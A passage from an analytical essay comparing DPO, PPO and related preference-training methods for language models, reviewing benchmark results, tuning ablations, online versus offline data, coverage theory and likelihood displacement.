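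They tested the models on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The coding score, for instance, is the average pass@10 on two sets of programming problems, and the reasoning score combines school mathematics with a mixed set of difficult tasks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Preference data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
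|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean of the five | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

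PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, but its overall lead was only 0.7 points. The lead was 0.1 on HH-RLHF, the conversations that Xu and colleagues also used. The choice of data mattered far more. Switching from the worst of the five datasets to the best raised DPO's average by 6.3 points.

Several category averages depend on a single dataset. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where training on volunteers' votes made the DPO model give more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower in safety. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and more than half of its deficit in truthfulness. Coding is the only category in which PPO led on all five datasets.

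Even on coding, much of the gap between PPO and DPO comes from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1. Averaged over the five datasets, PPO raised that to 46.4 and DPO lowered it to 43.5. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a more extreme form. None of the five datasets consists mainly of competitive programming problems with test cases, so this result is better evidence than theirs that ordinary preference training with DPO can damage a model's coding.

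Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a math question, even when the prompt contained no examples of this. They suggest this may explain the gains in reasoning. If so, PPO may have changed how the models present their work more than it changed their ability, though the effect on benchmark scores is the same.

The paper reports that PPO's overall advantage is statistically significant, with *p* below 0.05. A paired test on the five dataset averages gives about 0.04, which is not strong evidence. The test also ignores how much each average might change if the models were retrained. In the paper's appendix, the PPO set-up for UltraFeedback scored 61.7 in an experiment on training speed, against 62.2 in the main comparison. That half-point difference is nearly as large as the average gap between the algorithms,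 and it hints at how much scores can move.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a stronger base model, Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback. PPO averaged 64.9 and DPO 64.1. The accompanying text says DPO did better, but the table shows the reverse, so the wording is probably a slip. PPO's lead in coding shrank to 0.3 points, and both methods scored slightly below the SFT model there. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average to 65.8, but adding extra mathematics and code prompts to that set-up lowered it to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. PPO reached the highest scores in this study, but its results also depended on more choices, such as the reward model and the prompts.

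### Later attempts to find the gap

*Tulu 3* (2024), which Ivison and Lambert also worked on, reports on the next generation of the same open models, and this time PPO had no clear lead. In an early trial on UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 55.2 across the team's benchmarks, and PPO averaged 54.5 or 55.5, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. Neither method improved on the SFT model, which had scored 55.7. A version of DPO that adjusts for the length of each output scored from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on its settings, a range many times larger than any difference between DPO and PPO.

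The team later ran a more careful comparison, in which they trained a reward model on one of their DPO data mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times as much machine time. The researchers had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more work could well raise PPO's score. They did not reproduce PPO's lead with modest effort, but a team with more resources might have. The modest-effort result is still the relevant one for a developer with a fixed budget.

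Some 2025 work tries to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its data source. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on real user requests with DPO, varying how often the policy generated fresh outputs. They compared these runs with GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO that samples several outputs for each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. On one chat leaderboard, offline DPO won 53% of comparisons, GRPO 75% and fully online DPO 83%. Offline DPO also trailed on mathematics, where the online methods were close together.

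These results suggest that DPO's disadvantage in earlier comparisons came largely from its fixed data. Consistent with this, *Humanline* (2025) cites a finding that a version of PPO trained on static data performs about as well as offline DPO. It also says recent work agrees that online training has a higher ceiling, but it cites Ivison and colleagues in support, so this agreement partly repeats the 2024 evidence. The paper also notes that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO.

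Iterative DPO's failure on code is harder to explain this way, since that method also used fresh samples. The difference may come from how the studies handled hard problems. When all the sampled answers to a problem were wrong, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped it for that training step, while Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset. That solution may be so unlike the policy's own writing that DPO is again learning from unfamiliar text. Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed their samples at least every 100 training steps in the variants that did well. Neither study tested whether these choices explain the conflicting results.

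*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) comes closer to giving both algorithms the same feedback. Its tasks impose constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. DPO and GRPO started from the same model and used the same prompts and checking programs. For DPO, the researchers paired a sampled response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. GRPO did consistently better on both benchmarks. Better feedback can't explain GRPO's lead, but GRPO still had the advantage of learning from its own latest outputs.

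Theoretical work has also drawn on the programming result. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) reprints figures from the CodeContests experiment and argues that PPO makes better use of information about individual tokens. The explanation may be right, but reprinting the figures doesn't add a second measurement, and none of the later comparisons described here repeats the original experiment on APPS or CodeContests.

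### What changed besides the task

Neither of the two 2024 studies reran the film-review or Reddit experiments, and they changed more than the task, so comparing the old and new results can't establish that easy tasks had hidden PPO's strength. The models were larger, with 7 to 34 billion parameters in Xu and colleagues' study and 8 or 13 billion in Ivison and colleagues', against at most 6 billion in the original one. The preference data was new in almost every case, and so were the measures of success.

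HH-RLHF is the only dataset that all three studies used, and it provides weak evidence for a reversal. The original study had only a stand-in for PPO. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred PPO, but with only 100 queries, that preference can't be distinguished from chance. Human judges also preferred PPO. Ivison and colleagues found the two methods practically tied on the benchmarks they used.

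The PPO training had also changed. With the 34B model on introductory APPS problems, Xu and colleagues' first PPO configuration had a pass@5 of 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Adjustments to the training raised PPO's score to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same problems, so the researchers would have reported a clear advantage for DPO on code if they had stopped at their first PPO configuration. To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the tuning, someone would need to run the improved PPO on the original film reviews and Reddit posts, with the models and data that Rafailov and colleagues used.

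## Was it the tasks that misled, or the way the methods were run?

PPO's stronger results in 2024 may mean that the early experiments ran the methods badly, not that film reviews and Reddit posts were bad tests. On this view, DPO beat a poorly tuned PPO in 2023 and later fell behind because it learns from fixed data. If so, online methods should also win on the old tasks when researchers train them carefully. Several groups have since returned to the Reddit task, and online methods mostly won. The early ranking therefore probably depended a good deal on how the methods were run, although these reruns don't cover the film reviews.

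### How much tuning PPO needs

Xu and colleagues started from a standard PPO implementation and added three changes one at a time. They tested each version on the Anthropic dialogues (HH-RLHF) and on competitive programming problems. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | HH-RLHF, reward-model score | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
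|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, plain PPO achieved 94% of the best version's improvement over the SFT model. But on introductory programming problems, it solved fewer than half as many as the SFT model. A team that tested its PPO code only on dialogue would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

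Plain PPO would have lost to iterative DPO on code, but adding advantage normalization alone put PPO ahead at all three difficulty levels of APPS. On dialogue, even plain PPO beat both versions of DPO.

An output's advantage is roughly its reward minus the reward predicted by a second model, the critic. PPO raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Advantage normalization subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps updates at a similar scale across batches. The raw advantages on code are lopsided because every program earned a reward of either 10 or 0. Suppose 5% of programs pass and the critic always predicts the average reward, 0.5. A passing program then has an advantage of 9.5 and a failing one −0.5. Normalization changes these to about 4.4 and −0.2.

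Larger batches probably help on code because successes are rare. Plain PPO used batches of 64 samples, while the final set-up used 512 by default. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 53% of the time, and a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one. The policy can learn what to avoid from a batch of failures, but not what works. Dialogue doesn't have this problem, since the reward model gives every response a graded score.

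The last change is to the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to that model on hard tasks, so they let the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy by making its parameters a moving average of the trained policy's. This change might not help on a reward-KL frontier like the one for film reviews, because the frontier measures the policy's total divergence from the original model.

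The dialogue and code columns differ in more than the task. The dialogue runs used a 7-billion-parameter model and a learned reward, while the code runs used a 34-billion-parameter model and real test results. Still, the ablation shows that a poor implementation can go undetected on an easy test.

That lesson doesn't yet explain why PPO lost in 2023. Poor tuning can explain the loss only if tuning matters on the Reddit summarization task. If it mattered as little there as it does on these dialogues, a badly tuned PPO would have done nearly as well as a well-tuned one.

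### What fixed data does to DPO

DPO was more sensitive to the match between its starting model and its training data. Xu and colleagues varied both using SafeRLHF, the dialogue dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They began with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Rows two to four of the table add one change at a time.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
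|---|---|---|
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| + fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses first | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| + dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| + dropping pairs in which both responses are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, one round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | +1.69 | 99.5% |

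DPO's share of safe responses ranged from 55% to nearly 100%, depending on the data and the starting model. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the same Alpaca model that gave DPO its lowest share. Dropping certain pairs from the data made DPO more helpful than this PPO model, but far less safe. Dropping the same pairs also raised PPO's helpfulness, to 5.88, but lowered its share of safe responses to 92.6%.

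The contrast was greater on APPS. DPO had an average pass@5 of 0.24% when it started from the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama without fine-tuning, and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

Xu and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can fail when trained on fixed data. In it, there are three possible answers, and the reference policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The data contains a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has probability zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same minimal loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't learn to give the third answer, because the KL penalty rules out an answer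 that the reference never gives.

The example is extreme, because a real language model gives every output some probability and DPO training usually stops well before the minimum. The researchers still saw a milder form of the problem in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, DPO raised a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was not in the data.

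PPO depends on its preference data too, since its reward model learns from the same pairs. When the researchers trained on only one subset of HH-RLHF, PPO's dialogue score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO kept more than a third of its improvement over the SFT model, and DPO kept about a seventh.

### PPO on Reddit posts, with more care

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce the Reddit results of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size and the same learning rate for every run. They also documented more than 20 implementation details.

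Some of these details look trivial but change what the policy learns. For example, their reward model gives a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a text, so the researchers gave any summary without one a fixed score of −1. This also taught the policy to finish within the length limit. Many developers use the same marker to pad short texts. Supervised fine-tuning then ignores it, and the model may never learn to stop. One of the sample PPO summaries in the DPO paper ends in a long row of full stops. A policy that hadn't learned to stop might well write like this, but one sample isn't enough to establish the cause.

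GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the posters' own nearly 80% of the time. In the DPO paper, with a model of similar size, PPO had won 57% of such comparisons and DPO 61%. The judge there was GPT-4, which could account for part of the difference. Length could account for more of it, since PPO's summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's and its win rate rose with length. But PPO still beat the SFT model at any given length, whereas in the DPO paper people's preference for PPO's summaries over the SFT model's was too small to rule out chance.

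PPO went badly wrong on this task in two runs of the smallest models, which have 1 billion parameters. The policies moved roughly 50 and 85 nats away from the SFT model and started joining words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs scored higher on what PPO optimizes, the reward after the KL penalty. They used the same code and settings as the other runs of that size and differed only in random seed, so a team that trained a single model could have reported either that PPO works well on Reddit posts or that it is useless.

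So poor training hurts results much more on the Reddit task than it did on the HH-RLHF dialogues in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which makes it a plausible reason for PPO's weak results in 2023.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same preference pairs as the reward model, in the same order, to compare how well the two learn to predict the labels. DPO was less accurate on the validation pairs at all three sizes and with all four seeds. The researchers suspect that DPO has the harder optimization problem, because a reward model can change a score through its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

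### Simpler reinforcement learning

Other researchers doubted that PPO was the right online method. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that its complexity solves a problem that language models mostly don't have. Reinforcement learning often starts from a random policy, and a single bad update can do a lot of damage. PPO therefore limits the size of each update and uses a critic to make its estimates less noisy, though somewhat biased. An SFT model is a much better starting point because it already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step.

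Their experiments on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model support this. The limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. They also varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's estimates for unfinished outputs. At λ = 1, PPO uses the full reward that follows each token, and the critic serves only as a baseline. The reward was highest at this setting and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

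They proposed going back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treating the whole output as a single decision. REINFORCE raises the probability of an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average reward so far. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples *k* outputs for the same prompt and uses the other outputs as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)$$

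Here *R* is the reward after the KL penalty. If four outputs have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of 2 − 2/3, or about 1.3, the two middle outputs have 0, and the worst has about −1.3. Calculating these advantages doesn't require a critic.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF with Pythia and Llama models. They report that REINFORCE beat PPO for every pairing of dataset and base model, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT throughout. RAFT samples several outputs and fine-tunes the policy on the best one.

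On Reddit posts, an online method outperformed DPO in its usual offline form. But PPO, which is also online, lost to the simpler methods. Either PPO is a poor choice for this kind of training, or these PPO runs also needed better settings. Xu and colleagues got their strong results with λ at 1, the value that did best here, while Huang and colleagues used 0.95. Some of the disagreement about PPO may therefore be due to differences in the versions the teams ran.

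### The same loss on fixed and fresh data

Comparing DPO with PPO or RLOO changes both the loss and the source of the training text. Keeping the loss and changing only the source is more informative. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes this possible for DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that in this method the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. The loss can be DPO's or a related method's.

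Even this doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh data, because the language model also supplies new labels. Online DPO could beat offline DPO because its judge is better than the original labelers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by giving both methods the same original information. They used Reddit summaries, two parts of Anthropic's dialogue data (helpfulness and harmlessness) and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each dataset, they did the following:

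1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel all the pairs. From then on, this "golden" model stood in for people.
2. For the offline method, they trained a policy directly on the relabeled pairs.
3. For the online method, they trained a smaller preference model on the same relabeled pairs. It then judged fresh pairs of outputs from the policy during training.
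4. The golden model compared each policy's outputs with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. The researchers plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model.

Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, while IPO trains the gap toward a fixed target.

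The online method generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest on Reddit summaries and helpfulness. With 2,048 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1 percentage point, so this experiment could detect much smaller differences than the DPO paper's experiment could.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the result. The offline curve pools runs with different learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online method used one configuration for everything. However, that configuration came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on the Reddit task, which may have helped the online method there.

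The Reddit task can therefore show the benefit of fresh data, and does so more clearly than two of the three other datasets. PPO also had fresh data in 2023 but still failed to beat DPO on Reddit posts, most likely because poor training cancelled out the benefit.

This inference has a gap, because Tang and colleagues tested neither PPO nor DPO. They expected their findings to apply to both, but PPO has its own difficulties, such as training a critic. Their simulated labels are also more consistent than the human ones in the original Reddit data.

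### Why fresh data helps

Tang and colleagues tested whether online methods do better because their policies see a wider range of outputs during training. They saved every pair that the online run generated, along with its label. An offline method trained on these pairs in their original order would make the same updates and end with the same policy, so the researchers shuffled them. On most of the datasets, the offline method did little better with the shuffled pairs than with its original data.

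Coverage in the usual sense is therefore not enough. Timing also seems to matter, and a pair is most useful when it resembles what the policy would currently write. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond a certain point. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, since the shuffled data there brought the offline method much closer to the online one.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. The researchers created a new dataset by sampling both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which produced far better responses than the SFT model. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. In theory, it should have outperformed the policy that generated its data. The researchers suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data covers every possible output.

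Fixed data worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model that training starts from. The film-review experiment fully met this condition, so DPO's disadvantage there was probably as small as fixed data allows. The disadvantage should have been larger on Reddit posts, where none of the summaries came from DPO's own SFT model.

The accuracy of the preference model is another possible explanation. Like Huang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that a separate model predicts labels better than a policy trained offline. The separate model classified 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline policy peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, more accurate policies did not write noticeably better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet they classified slightly fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly.

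A policy can classify pairs well without writing well because the loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the two responses. The policy can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. All the policies became less likely to produce the preferred responses in the dataset, especially the offline ones. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, including some that nobody has judged. This is a milder version of the three-answer example from Xu and colleagues. An online policy can also shift probability to bad outputs, but these soon appear among its samples, where the preference model can penalize them.

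Coverage explained more of the gap between the online and offline methods when the researchers used a simpler loss, fine-tuning the policy only on the better response of each pair. The online version still did better on most of the datasets, but shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data. Timing may therefore matter mainly for losses that compare two responses, as DPO's does. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

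### A ranking of 18 algorithms

The broadest rerun of the Reddit task seems at first to restore DPO's lead over PPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) considered the search over settings in *Back to Basics* somewhat limited. They carried out more than 3,500 training runs on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. Their results table has 18 algorithms, of which seven matter most here. The figures are win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge.

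| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The abstract lists five methods as the consistent top performers: IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. IPO and best-of-N were top performers only on Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, both finished behind PPO, and IPO barely beat the SFT model.

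DPO beat PPO by 11 points on Reddit posts and by 10 on HH-RLHF, but this was an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training. We can therefore infer little from this result about the offline method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. It is better evidence that DPO's loss works well on fresh samples, which fits the view that fixed data was the offline method's main limitation.

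PPO may have been undertuned again. Spangher and colleagues varied its learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalization, the changes that helped most on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Those changes hardly mattered on dialogue, so they may not be what was missing. But the PPO model that Xu and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF lost to its SFT model in only 13 of 100 comparisons, a much clearer improvement than the 59% win rate here. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might give better results than their broad survey did.

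The measurements are also rather coarse. The judge compared outputs on 200 prompts, enough to tell a 60% win rate from a 50% one about four times in five. Telling two methods apart that reliably would take a difference of about 14 points between their win rates. A 95% interval for DPO's lead over PPO on Reddit posts runs from roughly 2 to 20 points, so chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain that lead, but the smaller differences among the leading methods mean very little.

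The researchers estimate that the judge is 70% accurate. If it made random errors on 30% of all pairs, even a perfect model would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, though within sampling error. More likely, the judge is right more often when one response is clearly better, and some of its errors favor particular styles. Errors that favor a style don't average out over more prompts. The ranking may also be different for larger models, because the policies had only 2 billion parameters and some runs collapsed into repeating a fragment of a word.

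### What carried over from Reddit posts

If results on Reddit posts predict results elsewhere, the task is useful despite its limits. As a rough check, I used the table from Spangher and colleagues to compare win rates on Reddit posts and on HH-RLHF, and the correlation across all 18 algorithms is 0.76. Three of the four algorithms that failed to beat the SFT model on Reddit posts also failed on HH-RLHF.

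Most of this correlation comes from the gap between good and bad methods. Among the nine algorithms with a win rate of at least 60% on Reddit posts, the correlation falls to about 0.25. Correlations tend to shrink when only the top of a range is included, and nine methods are too few for a precise estimate. But the win rates of these nine on HH-RLHF ranged from 49% to 69%, and their Reddit results did little to predict which would do well. On this evidence, a researcher could use Reddit summaries to discard a bad algorithm, but not to choose among the good ones.

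The advantage of online training has been more consistent across tasks. Tang and colleagues found it on all four of their datasets, including Reddit posts. Lanchantin and colleagues later found it for DPO on general chat and mathematics, using a model about ten times as large as most of the policies in Tang's study. RLOO also beat offline DPO on both Reddit posts and HH-RLHF.

Reward models trained on Reddit summaries also transferred well, at least to summaries of news articles. Huang and colleagues' largest models agreed with human labels on 68.9% of the Reddit validation pairs and 68.6% of the news pairs, which were not in the training data.

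Success on HH-RLHF doesn't reliably predict success on harder tasks. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, two PPO implementations scored nearly the same on HH-RLHF, though one improved a model's programming and the other ruined it. HH-RLHF is the second dataset in both *Back to Basics* and the 18-algorithm ranking, but a method that does well on both Reddit posts and HH-RLHF could still fail on code.

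## What goes unseen when all outputs look alike?

Film-review continuations and Reddit summaries are narrow kinds of text. The preference pairs for the reviews came from the same model that DPO then trained, and many of the Reddit pairs came from models trained on the same task, so the pairs resemble what the trained policy is likely to write. Chat and code are much more varied. A chatbot can answer a request with a refusal, a question, a list or an essay, and a programming problem has many correct solutions and far more incorrect ones. Most of these possible outputs never appear in the preference data, so DPO's effect on them depends on how its training generalizes.

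### An output missing from the loss

The three-answer example from Xu and colleagues is the simplest case of this problem. Its only pair compares outputs 1 and 2, which the reference policy finds equally likely, and output 1 wins. If the trained policy gives these two outputs probabilities *a* and *b*, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

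This reaches its minimum of zero at *b* = 0, for any positive *a*, even if output 3 gets 0.9 of the probability.

Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that any policy PPO finds by maximizing a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. The first result means that DPO does not protect against the errors a reward model would make, because every reward model has a matching policy that fits the pairs equally well. The second holds because the reference policy never produces output 3, which makes PPO's KL penalty for producing it infinite.

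Real language models give every output some probability, which removes this barrier. Suppose the reference policy gives output 3 a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The DPO loss doesn't change, so putting 0.9 on output 3 still minimizes it. But PPO can now reach the same policy if, with β at 0.1, the reward model scores output 3 just 0.61 higher than output 1, and the single pair can't rule that out. The theorem's strict separation disappears when the reference policy covers every output and the reward model can take any values. The two methods then differ in how likely they are to end up at a bad solution.

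Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that DPO's bad solutions also exist in a more general setting. They assume that no output appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each output's probability separately. Even if the reference policy gives every output a positive probability, some policies that minimize the loss put nearly all their probability on outputs absent from the data. A larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't eliminate it as a solution.

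Ordinary training may still avoid these solutions, even though the loss allows them. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each of the three outputs and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent raises output 1's score, lowers output 2's by the same amount and leaves output 3's unchanged. This moves the policy toward the good solution. Once the first two scores have each moved by 3, output 1 has a probability of 99.7%, and output 3 has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

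This changes when outputs share parameters, as they do in a real language model, because an update for one output also affects others. Xu and colleagues saw DPO favor an unseen response in a simulation with a small neural network, whose outputs share parameters in this way.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a more precise account of what each method needs from its data. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, as they do for the film reviews. Global coverage then means that there is a limit *C* on how much more probable any policy could make any output:

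$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and output }y$$

Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can fit the true rewards almost perfectly on the data and still do arbitrarily badly on the objective, because its KL divergence from the reference is unbounded. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to *C* times the square root of its error on the data. Online methods have a similar guarantee with *C* replaced by the local limit, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

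The advantage comes from where each method applies the KL penalty. PPO computes it on fresh samples from its own policy, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy drifts toward strange outputs. DPO controls the policy only on the outputs in its pairs. PPO's guarantee also requires bounded rewards. If scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the best policy's KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO could also fail in a three-output example if scores were unbounded, but consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalize rewards.

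These guarantees are hard to apply to actual models. "Every policy" includes one that always writes the same improbable text. If the reference policy gives each token of a 50-token text a probability of 1%, the text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so *C* must be at least 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the bound to be informative. PPO's bound can also be loose. With *R* at 1 and β at 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20 nats. The theory gives a reason to expect DPO to need broader data, but not a way to predict the gap on a particular task. Tang and colleagues' experiments with shuffled data also suggest that coverage is only part of the explanation.

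Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
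| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain in win rate is convincing only for the larger model. For the smaller one, it is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three seeds. HyPO clearly reduced the drift at both sizes. Its win rates were still lower than those published for PPO, which the researchers take as a sign that their theory doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage.

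The Reddit task can therefore expose DPO's drift if someone measures it. The original DPO paper plotted KL divergence for film reviews but reported only win rates for Reddit posts. At 45 to 69 nats, the DPO policies here had moved about as far as the two PPO runs that broke down in Huang and colleagues' experiments, yet the DPO policies still won more than 40% of their comparisons. A reader who saw only the win rates would have no reason to suspect that much drift.

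Results were similar for general chat. DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with an LLM judge, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

### Bringing the model closer to the data

If unfamiliar data is the problem, fine-tuning the starting model on similar text should help. In Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment, this fine-tuning raised DPO's share of safe responses by 16 points, to 71.8%. They attribute the improvement to a smaller mismatch between the model and the preference data. However, the extra fine-tuning used only safe responses, so it also taught the model directly to answer safely.

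The original Alpaca model gave safe responses 41.6% of the time before DPO, and the paper's main results list an SFT model at 52.1%, which is probably the same model after the extra fine-tuning. If so, about 10 of the 16 points between the two models were there before DPO. DPO then added about 14 points to the original model and 20 to the fine-tuned one. That difference fits the mismatch explanation, but fine-tuning on a mixture of safe and unsafe responses would have been a cleaner test.

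Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own responses, made almost every response safe but left the model far less helpful than PPO did, even though only the DPO run started from the model with the extra fine-tuning. When PPO started from that model too, its helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 4.47. Fresh responses didn't fix DPO's low helpfulness, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain it. The film-review task has no equivalent of a model that becomes safer without becoming more useful, because a single score measures everything that counts there.

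### When the preferred output becomes less likely

Training on pairs can make even the preferred output less likely, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred outputs falls while the loss improves. This is harmless if the outputs that gain probability are equally good, but the researchers call it catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

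Researchers had earlier attributed drops in the preferred output's probability to long outputs, conflicts between training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed the first two factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the tokens that gained were variants such as "yes".

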